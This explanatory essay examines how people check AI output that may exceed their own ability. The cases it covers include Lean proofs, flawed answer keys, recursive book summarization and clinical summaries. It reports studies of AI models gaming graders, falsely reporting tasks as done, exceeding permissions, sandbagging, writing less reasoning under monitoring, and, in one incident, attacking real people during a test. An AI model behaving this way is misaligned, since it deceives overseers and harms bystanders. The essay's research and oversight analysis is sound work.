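Some superhuman results are easy to check by hand. Mathematicians had failed for decades to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial functions that move the points of a space. It held that if such a function stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it, so no two points can land in the same place. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a three-dimensional counterexample that a language model had found. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains that it fits in a single social media post. Checking it requires only computing a determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and confirming that several points land in the same place.

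When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, the company privately asked several mathematicians to verify the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The mathematicians had to follow the argument themselves, so this kind of check works only as long as some people can understand the proof.

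Lean removes that requirement. It is a programming language in which an author writes definitions, a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel then uses the same fixed rules to check that each step follows from earlier ones, whether a student or a superhuman AI wrote the proof.

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and the release included a Lean proof. The conjecture held that if a smooth space can be matched point for point with the four-dimensional sphere by a map that is continuous in both directions, then it can also be matched by a map that is smooth, with no kinks, in both directions. The model constructed a counterexample, known as an exotic sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the checker accepted the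 proof, which relies only on Lean's standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

That check covers only the theorem in the file, which is that at least one exotic sphere exists. OpenAI's six accompanying papers also include the stronger claim that there are infinitely many. The lead paper detects exotic spheres with a tool called Khovanov homology, but the Lean proof uses a different method that involves counting objects called monopoles. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, joked that the Khovanov argument, which builds on Morrison's earlier research, has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started a project to write one.

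People also have to read the theorem, because formal language can differ from ordinary mathematics in ways that are easy to overlook. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a statement about subtraction can be true in Lean but false in ordinary mathematics. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, about an earlier OpenAI release, warns that a bad translation produces a theorem that is "true and off target", with no visible failure. In a Lean community thread, someone who had written a purported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, admitted misunderstanding how Lean restricts the domains of functions. The first version had also defined the hypothesis without proving it.

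Computational Complexity's blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) followed OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Readers of the post discussed how far to trust a Lean certificate. One thought that bugs in Lean show up only in examples built to exploit them, and that a mistake in coding the statement was more likely. Another could imagine a swarm of AIs finding and exploiting such a bug. The checklist in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) starts with whether the Lean statement matches the conjecture without hidden assumptions.

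Even a correct theorem needs interpretation. Quanta Magazine points out that the equations of fluid flow describe an ideal fluid that can be divided forever, but real fluids consist of molecules, so a breakdown in the equations need not occur in water. For one of its own results, Anthropic had two mathematicians examine what the result meant and how it related to earlier research, while another employee worked with the AI on a Lean proof.

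Reading a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof, so people can oversee a mathematician who is much more capable than they are if they can write down precisely what they want. Nobody knows how to write down precisely what it means for a summary to contain what an emergency physician needs.

### Answer keys with more errors than the AI

Many tasks with short, definite answers are checked against an expert's solution instead of a proof, and an AI can become more reliable than the expert. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems with hard-to-guess answers. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and every corrected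 solution agreed with the model's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

Older physics tests have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by physicists of questions that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had apparently failed on every attempt. The physicists examined 152 such cases from three tests drawn from public exercises and exams. They attributed 4 to errors by the model and the rest to faults in the questions, answer keys or grading. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

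As a model improves, a disagreement with the answer key becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of problems and the key on 2%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the key is wrong about 15% of the time. If the model's error rate falls to 2% and the problems become hard enough that the key is wrong on 6%, the key is wrong in about three quarters of disagreements.

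Both teams looked for errors in the answer keys mainly where the model seemed to have failed, so they could easily have missed errors shared by the model and the key. Some of the experts in *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Similarly, a mistake in an AI summary can look correct when AI-written notes in the chart contain the same mistake.

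The physicists could resolve the disagreements they examined because they understood the calculations well enough to redo them. If the gap in ability between the AI and the checker were larger, the checker might see that the AI and the answer key disagreed but have no way to tell which was right.

### Summarizing novels without reading them

Even a good reference can take too long to consult. In 2021, an OpenAI team wanted to train GPT-3, an early language model, to summarize whole books, mostly novels (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The team needed people to judge the summaries, but the labelers it paid to write and rate examples took over 12 hours on average to read a book. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for a whole book.

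They therefore broke the task into a tree of smaller summarization tasks. Software cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage. The software then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarize again, and repeated this until a single summary remained, typically after four rounds. With each passage, the model also received summaries of the preceding text for context.

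Labelers trained the model on individual steps of the tree by writing summaries for it to imitate and by choosing the better of two summaries it had written. A second model learned to predict these choices, and further training pushed the summarizer towards outputs that the second model scored highly. The labelers judged each summary only against the text that the summarizer had received. This text was a passage from the book at the bottom of the tree and a set of shorter summaries higher up, so labelers could judge a summary of the whole book without having read it.

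A labeler took over 50 times as long to read and summarize a book as to complete one step of the tree. In the time it took to collect 100,000 examples and comparisons, the labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

Evaluating the method still required people to read books. The team chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that human summaries also sometimes received. The team describes this as matching human-written summaries for about 5% of books. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency.

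Some of the failures came from the tree itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler one level up, who saw only that summary, would have had little reason to doubt it. Such errors accumulate. If each round preserved a given fact 90% of the time, four rounds would preserve it only 66% of the time. The tree can also lose a theme, such as slowly growing resentment, when each detail is too small for a chapter summary. A chart poses the same problem when a patient loses a little weight before each of ten visits.

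The method needs a source text at the bottom of the tree, because labelers' judgements depend on the book's text only when they compare a passage with its summary. Without the passages, labelers could still prefer the more coherent of two summaries, but they could not tell whether either was accurate. Wu and colleagues think the general techniques could apply to any task. Their example is a report on climate change, which might be split into questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. But that is a question about the world, so a labeler would need studies or measurements to judge the answer.

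Current models can process a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree, but a person still needs twelve hours to read one.

### Waiting for the answer

A forecast has no reference when it is made but usually gets one later. If an AI gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a checker who knows no meteorology can wait a day and see whether it rains. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This forecast would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rained and 0.7² = 0.49 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and with enough forecasts the checker can use the average to rank systems that all predict the weather better than she does.

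Forecasts of rare events take a long time to check. Suppose one AI puts a factory's risk of a serious accident at 10% a year and another puts it at 1%. A year without an accident is 1.1 times as likely if the lower estimate is right (0.99 / 0.90), which is very weak evidence for it. If the years are independent, it takes 32 accident-free years to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

Researchers can avoid some of the wait by using answers that people have already found but the model hasn't seen. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests testing AI agents on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. The method covers only problems that people have solved.

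A reference that arrives late is still useful if acting on a wrong answer in the meantime does little damage. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through an invisible ether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show how science recovers from bad judgement through repeated attempts. The decades of delay mattered little in this case because the mistaken belief was harmless.

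### Judging whether a new AI is safe

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people who assess the safety of advanced AI have no adequate reference to check against and can't safely wait for one. They consider a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the study of how to get AI systems to act as people intend. Each generation of agents helps estimate the probability that the next is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents. The paper's main claim is that developers could end up deploying a dangerously misaligned AI even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

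The argument depends on distinguishing fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise from those that are hard. Checking whether a picture contains a bus is easy to supervise because people can tell, even if they cannot specify how. On what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically flawed. Adding reviewers would help if their mistakes were random, but if most reviewers make the same mistake, extra reviewers will repeat it and a model trained on their verdicts will learn it.

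One of these tasks is deciding what safety tests show. Developers cannot test a powerful AI by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes such as tests of honesty. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model" when it released it, citing, among other evidence, a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. The company had built the test in response to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its permissions 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is good evidence about similar situations, but somebody has to judge how much it shows about others. OpenAI noted in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

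Combining the evidence is another such task, because studies can share an assumption. Suppose reviewers first think a new AI is as likely to be scheming as not, and then ten studies find no sign of scheming. A safe AI would pass every study, and a scheming one would have an even chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a scheming AI would pass all ten only once in 1,024 times, so the probability that this one is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how such systems behave, and that a scheming AI would therefore pass them all, the probability of scheming is about 9%. Ninety more studies based on that theory would barely lower it. The forty apixaban notes would have the same weakness if most were copies.

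Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the AI's to be harder to find, partly because training favours work that looks right to reviewers. AI agents may also make errors that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Agents with the same training will tend to share errors. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review carefully, and they may eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow.

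In most fields, later work would expose many of these errors. But if developers deploy a scheming AI because an assessment was too optimistic, the AI could cause catastrophic harm before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must perform these tasks reliably the first time.

One objection is that training on checkable tasks may also improve performance on uncheckable ones. Models already write well, for example, although nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is easy to supervise because people can recognize good writing and reward it. They also point out that researchers cannot directly measure improvement on a task they cannot score. The improvement could still happen, but it would be hard to know whether it had.

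People could also split the assessment into smaller questions, as Wu and colleagues split a book. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this helps if people can judge the smaller questions more reliably. But one of those questions might be how much an experiment on a specially built model reveals about the new AI, and experts may disagree about that. The overall assessment would then be built from disputed judgements, whereas Wu and colleagues built their summaries from passages of text. People would also have to combine uncertain answers that share assumptions, which existing methods do not handle well.

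The claim that alignment lacks safe feedback seems too strong for current systems. The Hugging Face incident was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI learned enough from it to build a test. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models often state their intentions while reasoning. The main question is whether dangerous behaviour will appear first in milder forms, as Cotra hopes. If it does, developers can correct their methods as other engineers do, but they would not have that chance with a treacherous turn.

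The paper does not estimate how often the errors it describes would occur. It also does not show that human researchers working without AI would produce a reliable assessment. They too would have to rely on substitutes for the behaviour they care about.

### Where clinical summaries fit

Checking a clinical summary is mostly like checking a summary of a novel, since people can understand the source but need hours to read it. Some facts can be checked only later, when the patient wakes up or a test result comes back, and what to include is partly a matter of judgment.

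Among superhuman tasks, clinical summarization most resembles condensing a large body of material that people can read, such as millions of documents in a lawsuit or every published trial of a drug. An AI could do this better than any person because nobody could read it all, but a lawyer could still open the contract behind a particular sentence in the summary. The resemblance is weaker for more technical material. A physician can understand the notes in a chart, but someone checking a summary of research on exotic spheres may open the right paper and be unable to follow it.

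Clinical summarization differs from formal proof because a physician has to decide which sentences to check, whereas Lean checks every step. It also differs from judging whether a new AI is safe overall, but that judgement may involve a similar task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of alignment research into a few new pieces of work for people to review. Researchers would score these by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. A reviewer could also compare the condensed version with the original studies, as a physician compares a summary with a chart, so findings about how physicians do this might apply. But the comparison could not reveal a false assumption that the studies shared, and the reviewer could not ask a patient, as a physician can.

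## Strategic and non-strategic errors

The false statement that the physician's patient takes apixaban was an unplanned error. If the summarizer had put it where it expected her not to look, she could have learned little about it from the errors she had caught before. Planning is hard to observe directly, but it is easier to observe how a system's errors change when the checking changes. Errors fall into three kinds based on how they change.

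An indifferent error does not depend on who checks the summary. If the note about the stomach bleed didn't fit within the summarizer's input limit, the summary would omit the bleed whoever checked it. Replacing the physician with a pharmacist would not help, and neither would retraining the model on the pharmacist's approval, because the model cannot report a note it never received.

A selected error is one that training on approval has left in place, and only retraining makes it rarer. Suppose raters liked summaries that gave a dose for every drug but seldom looked the doses up. The model would learn to supply a dose even where the notes give conflicting ones. A stricter checker would not change the finished model's output until developers retrained it on the checker's judgements.

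A strategic error can change as soon as the system expects something different from its reviewer. For example, a model that had put its guesses below the first paragraph would move them if it learned that a new reviewer starts at the end.

| Kind of error | New checker, same model | Model retrained on the new checker's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | No change | Little or no change |
| Selected | No change | Errors she catches become rarer |
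| Strategic | Changes once the model learns about her | Changes again, perhaps only in where the errors appear |

### Training on approval

Training can concentrate errors where checkers don't look, even if the model has no intentions. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI agents that do safety research. If developers reward an agent for work that reviewers judge correct, training will reduce the mistakes that reviewers catch. A mistake that reviewers reliably miss doesn't lower the agent's reward, so training doesn't remove it. The mistakes that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

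The same would happen to a summarizer that a hospital tuned on its clinicians' corrections. Suppose a thousand summaries contain 50 dosing errors, of which clinicians catch 80%, and 50 serious omissions, of which they catch 10%. They catch 45 of the 100 errors. If training then removes each type of error in proportion to how often clinicians catch it, 10 dosing errors and 45 omissions remain, and clinicians catch about 23% of them.

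The improved summarizer makes 55 errors instead of 100, and 42 or 43 get past the clinicians instead of 55. The clinicians check exactly as they did before, but the share of errors they catch has halved. Someone who saw only that share might reasonably suspect that the summarizer had learned to hide its mistakes.

Approval can also create errors, although in this example it only filters them out. If clinicians prefer confident summaries, training rewards the model for turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia", and more errors may get through than before. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models on the approval of time-pressed judges.

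Clinicians' edits are an especially poor guide to accuracy, because clinicians can only edit what they notice. A summary that nobody read looks the same in the data as a summary that needed no changes. A model trained on edits from readers who seldom open the chart, like the physicians in Verma and colleagues' study, would learn more about preferred wording than about what is in the chart.

Human approval can shape a hospital's summarizer even if the hospital trains nothing. Epic's tool sent notes to GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained partly on people's ratings of its answers. Those raters were not checking the hospital's charts, but if they favoured answers that looked complete, the summaries could reflect that preference. A vendor that tries twenty prompts and keeps the one physicians like best also selects for approval, without changing the model. It is therefore much safer to claim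 that clinical summarizers don't make strategic errors than to claim that their errors have nothing to do with checkers.

### Scribes and billing

AI scribes complicate the distinction because several people check the notes, and any intent behind an error may belong to a company rather than a model. American insurers often pay more for a visit if the note records more complicated problems. The doctor, who was at the visit, reviews the scribe's draft but has little reason to spend time deleting a plausible extra finding that does the patient no obvious harm and earns the clinic money. An insurer's auditor may later compare the signed note with the bill, but usually has no recording of the visit.

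A company could exploit this without anyone deciding to overstate anything. It might keep whichever version of the product raised revenue per visit, and that version might record too much. If a manager discovered that the gain came from invented findings and kept the version anyway, the company would be behaving strategically, even though the model's errors came only from selection. If insurers announced plans for stricter audits, the model's output would not change, but the company might release a different version the next month.

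Higher bills alone would not show that a scribe exaggerates. Doctors' own notes leave out some of what was discussed, so a scribe that recorded it could support a higher bill honestly. An invented finding does not prove a billing motive either. Two scribes added physical examinations to notes on telephone consultations. These additions could help justify a bill, but a model that had only learned that notes usually contain examinations would add them too.

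A better test would be to run the same recordings through the product twice, once as the company configures it for clinics that earn more for complicated visits and once as it configures it for clinics that receive a fixed sum per patient whatever the diagnosis. If unsupported findings appeared only in the first set of notes, somebody had probably tuned the product with billing in mind.

Billing can also affect AI notes through the human notes that models learn from. Berdahl and colleagues observed trainee emergency physicians and found that their notes recorded questions about far more symptoms than the audio confirmed. American billing rules at the time gave credit for the number of body systems covered, which may help explain stock phrases such as "all other systems negative". A model trained on such notes could reproduce the padding even if its developer and its buyer had nothing to gain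 from it.

### Error and fraud in auditing

Auditors have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. International Standard on Auditing 240, which sets out their responsibilities for fraud, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the act that caused a misstatement in the accounts was intentional. Under the standard, auditors must assume they are more likely to miss fraud than error, because people who commit fraud may forge documents, collude or lie to them.

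Auditors need different checks when someone may be concealing something. An auditor who is worried only about error can examine a random sample of invoices, find that 1% are wrong, and estimate that about 1% of the others are too. But if a bookkeeper knows that the auditor always examines the largest invoices, the bookkeeper can falsify only smaller ones and pass the check. The standard therefore requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable. Auditors also ask banks directly about a client's balances, because a client can forge a bank statement.

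The standard also covers a pattern that closely resembles selected error. Accounts contain many estimates, such as how long a machine will last or how many customers will fail to pay. Each estimate may be defensible, but if they all err on the side of higher profit, the auditor has to consider whether management is biased.

Such a pattern can arise without fraud. Suppose a clerk makes 100 honest mistakes, half of which raise reported profit and half of which lower it. A manager whose bonus depends on profit finds the low figures disappointing, so he investigates and corrects 80% of the mistakes that lower profit but only 20% of those that raise it. That leaves 40 mistakes that raise profit and 10 that lower it, so the accounts overstate profit much as falsified accounts would.

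An auditor who finds this pattern can respond without first establishing intent. Under the standard, others determine whether fraud has legally occurred, and the lopsided errors are reason enough for the auditor to look harder. Similarly, if nearly all of an AI summarizer's remaining mistakes are of a type that its reviewers miss, it seems sensible for the hospital to bring in a different kind of reviewer, whether or not the model planned the mistakes.

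The cause of the errors still affects what happens after a new reviewer is added. She will see a fair picture of selected errors until developers also train the model on her approval, but the model may move strategic errors out of her view as soon as it learns about her.

### Asking a system about itself

People who oversee an AI can question it, as auditors question managers, or test its abilities and set its permissions accordingly. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse when this works. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. The paper treats any test as a kind of report, since an AI that understood the consequences could choose its score.

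One assumption is that an AI can hide a capability but can't fake one, just as a mathematician can fail an exam on purpose but can't pass it without knowing the material. Under this assumption, a high score is solid evidence of ability, while a low score may mean that the AI is weak or that it is "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

In one of their examples, the consequences can be calculated exactly. The right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI sees θ and picks an action a, which might be an amount of money to spend. The human's loss is (a − θ)², so she wants a to equal θ. The AI prefers θ + b, where b is its bias, so if left alone it overspends by b every time and her loss is b². Its capability c is the most it can spend.

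The human can't see θ, but she can set a spending cap. A cap restrains the AI when it would overspend, but also stops it from spending enough when θ is high. For a cap k larger than b, raising it slightly changes the human's expected payoff at the rate

(1 − k)² − b²

This is zero when k = 1 − b, which is the best cap if the AI can reach it. With a bias of 0.25, the best cap is 0.75, which reduces her average loss from 0.0625 to about 0.042.

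Suppose she faces one of two AIs and doesn't know which. The weak AI can spend up to 0.8 and the strong one up to 1. If the strong AI is less biased (b = 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the weak AI), she wants to cap the strong one at 0.9 and the weak one at 0.6. She can do this by offering the higher cap to any AI that passes a hard test. Only the strong AI can pass, and it has an incentive to, so she does as well as if she had known which one she faced.

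If the biases are the other way round, she would like to let the weak AI spend its maximum of 0.8 and cap the strong one at 0.6. But the strong AI can fail the test on purpose, be mistaken for the weak one and spend 0.8. She therefore can't give a higher cap to an AI that fails, and her best option is to give both the same cap. If the two AIs are equally likely, that cap is about 0.71, which is too tight for the weak AI and too loose for the strong one.

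Bergemann and colleagues prove the general version. When bias falls as capability rises, testing lets the human do as well as if she knew the AI's capability and bias. When bias rises with capability, she does no better with testing than with a single cap for every AI, and they call elicitation "futile". Asking an AI how capable it is then doesn't help her set its permissions, because a stronger and more biased AI could also give any answer that earned more freedom.

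In this very simple model, the AI knows its own capability and bias and pursues its own preferences, and the human already knows how bias varies with capability, which nobody knows about real systems. The result also depends on the AI being strategic. An ordinary summarizer that marks the lines it is least sure of may mark the wrong ones, but a hospital can check a few hundred marks against the charts to learn how far to trust them. With a strategic system, the hospital would also have to worry that the system marked lines differently during the check than in routine use.

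### Evidence from current models

AI agents sometimes report unfinished work as done. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task in 29% of samples. Both models are a few generations old. It is unclear from the rates what kind of error these are. Training may have selected for false reports by rewarding claims of success that no grader verified, or the agents may have made false reports because they expected nobody to check.

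Overseers have an advantage over auditors here because researchers can run copies of one model under different beliefs about who is checking, whereas nobody can rerun a bookkeeper's year with a different auditor. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this experiment. It used versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, from different points in a training run that aimed to increase capability and included no safety training.

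The researchers wanted to know whether the model followed its developers' wishes or its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. When the grader rewards what developers want, a model behaves the same way whichever it follows, so the researchers had to make the two disagree. Describing the disagreement in the prompt might not have worked, because a capable model might not believe the description, or might recognize a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

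Researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other version reversed these preferences. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then got a coding task that made it choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

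A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Learning that the grader rewards completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the earlier one.

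Setting the two preferences against each other was essential. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's wishes, and models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. With opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

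The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence on these also tended to grow over the training run. When the documents put users, leadership and a fictional EU law in conflict, their relative influence changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to any document they read.

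Højmark and colleagues trained the model between measurements, so its behaviour did not quite change "at once". But they trained it on descriptions of the grader and never rewarded it for breaking a promise, so the change has to come from what it had learned about the grader. The experiment does not show the model putting errors where a checker won't look. The results also come from unreleased versions of one model on a narrow set of tasks, and safety training may change them. The grader's influence on the model grew over a run that was meant to increase capability, which is relevant to the question that Bergemann and colleagues leave open, but a single run can't establish a general trend.

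The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies the related question of how easily monitors, often other AI models, can catch an AI that misbehaves. AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

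*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes findings about both what AI models can do and what they tend to do. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving specified content out of it when researchers instruct them to. Neither result shows how often models do either unprompted. But OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning as soon as they learned that a monitor was watching. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with its reasoning, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

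Models also respond when they suspect they are being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation. Because a model can consider this without acting on it, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where it treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts in Anthropic's behavioural audit met that standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about how the choices changed. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or do something harmful because it thinks the situation isn't real.

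That last kind of harm may have occurred in July 2026, when an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted a cyberattack on real people who had no part in the AISI test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A simple mistake about what was real does not explain those cases well. But the model could have been rationalizing or failing to apply what it knew, and neither requires a plan to deceive anyone.

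### Whether to call this strategic

The promise experiment is the best evidence that some of this behaviour is strategic. The model acted differently because of what it believed its checker would reward, although nobody had rewarded the new behaviour, and it often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning. This fits the definition of a strategic error. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in Anthropic's documentation where a Mythos model weighed how suspicious its answer would look to anyone who checked.

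One objection is that a model could respond quickly to checking without understanding it. Bergemann and colleagues describe an "evolutionary" route to the same behaviour. If developers retrain or remove models whenever they detect misconduct, the models that survive will tend to be those that misbehave only when oversight is weak. Such a model might respond immediately to signs of oversight without representing a checker. This is a good objection to inferring thoughts from behaviour, but it gives an overseer little reassurance, because errors that appear only when she isn't looking are equally hard to find whether or not the model reasoned its way to them.

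"Strategic" as defined here is a broader term than "scheming". It covers a single broken promise, while scheming also requires a hidden objective, which the promise experiment does not show. People are more careful when somebody will check their work, and few would call that scheming. A model may treat the grader's approval as an end in itself or seek it to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish between the two. The difference would matter a great deal once graders lost their power over the model, because a model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep seeking it.

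"Strategic" seems the right word for some behaviour of some current models in particular settings, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a model as a whole. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does on certain tasks. They suggest that a model might simply try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training.

### How far the clinical claim holds

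A summarizer like Epic's has little basis for behaving strategically, because it is given no information about who will check its summary or what will happen if they find a mistake. The same underlying model might behave strategically as an agent that searches records, drafts orders and receives a score for its work. The claim that clinical errors are non-strategic therefore depends on how these tools are currently designed, and it could become false as hospitals adopt more autonomous ones.

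Nobody appears to have tested the claim on a clinical summarizer, although a hospital could do so fairly cheaply. It could give a model the same charts with one of two additions to the prompt. The first would state that a pharmacist will compare every drug in the summary with the chart. The second would state that a pharmacist will use the drug list to prepare the patient's medicines, without mentioning checks. Both indicate that the drugs matter, but only the first suggests that someone will find the model's mistakes. If both reduced drug errors equally, the model was probably only responding to the emphasis. If the first reduced them much more, the model's accuracy would depend on its beliefs about oversight. A null result would be weaker evidence, since the model might not believe either addition.

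A summarizer with no information about its readers could still perform differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers often evaluate summarizers on public collections such as MIMIC-III, the hospital records that Liu and colleagues used, and a recent model may well recognize them. If it summarized charts more accurately when it classified them as a test, its score would overstate its accuracy on the ward. Lower accuracy on the ward would not prove that this had happened, however, because a working hospital's charts also differ from the test charts in length, layout and the kinds of patients they describe.

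## How people check AI text when the source is available

A physician who doubts an AI summary can open the chart. Researchers have measured how people check AI output in this or similar situations, using hospital summaries, messages to patients, mammograms and difficult exam questions. Several experiments used seeded errors, planted so that the researchers would know what a careful checker should catch. None of the experiments involved an AI that tried to mislead its checkers.

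### Editing hospital summaries

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' and AI versions of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened during the stay. The study used 100 stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The patients' own doctors had already written a hospital course for each stay, and a tool from Epic, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, drafted a second one. Ten trainee doctors edited both versions without knowing which one the AI had written. For each patient, a trainee had 10 minutes to read the chart and 3 minutes to improve each version.

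On average, the trainees changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the doctors' versions. Eight senior physicians, who also had 10 minutes with each chart, then compared the edited versions in 200 ratings. They found the AI versions more complete. But they judged the doctors' version to have fewer confabulations (hallucinations and other false entries) in 52 ratings, though only slightly better in 43 of those, and the AI's to have fewer in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129.

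The study can't show that the trainees trusted the AI drafts too much. They added nearly twice as much text to the doctors' drafts, but the AI drafts covered the required topics more consistently and may have left less to fix. The AI drafts may also have started with more false entries, which the study can't rule out because the senior physicians rated only the edited versions. The tool wrote summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one of several possible causes, and they suspect that their time limits inflated the number of errors that got through. They have since worked with Epic to link facts in the drafts to the notes behind them.

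### Planted errors in patient messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. The researchers had planted errors in four of the replies, so they knew what the physicians missed. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the errors in each faulty draft, and on average a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician fixed all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the experiment.

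The AI drafts were replies to patients, not chart summaries, which affects what a checker had to do. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four faulty drafts: one misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

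Only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis, although the case showed textbook signs of it. They could find this error by reading a message and recognizing an emergency they had all studied, without searching a long record. So a lack of time to look things up cannot fully explain the misses.

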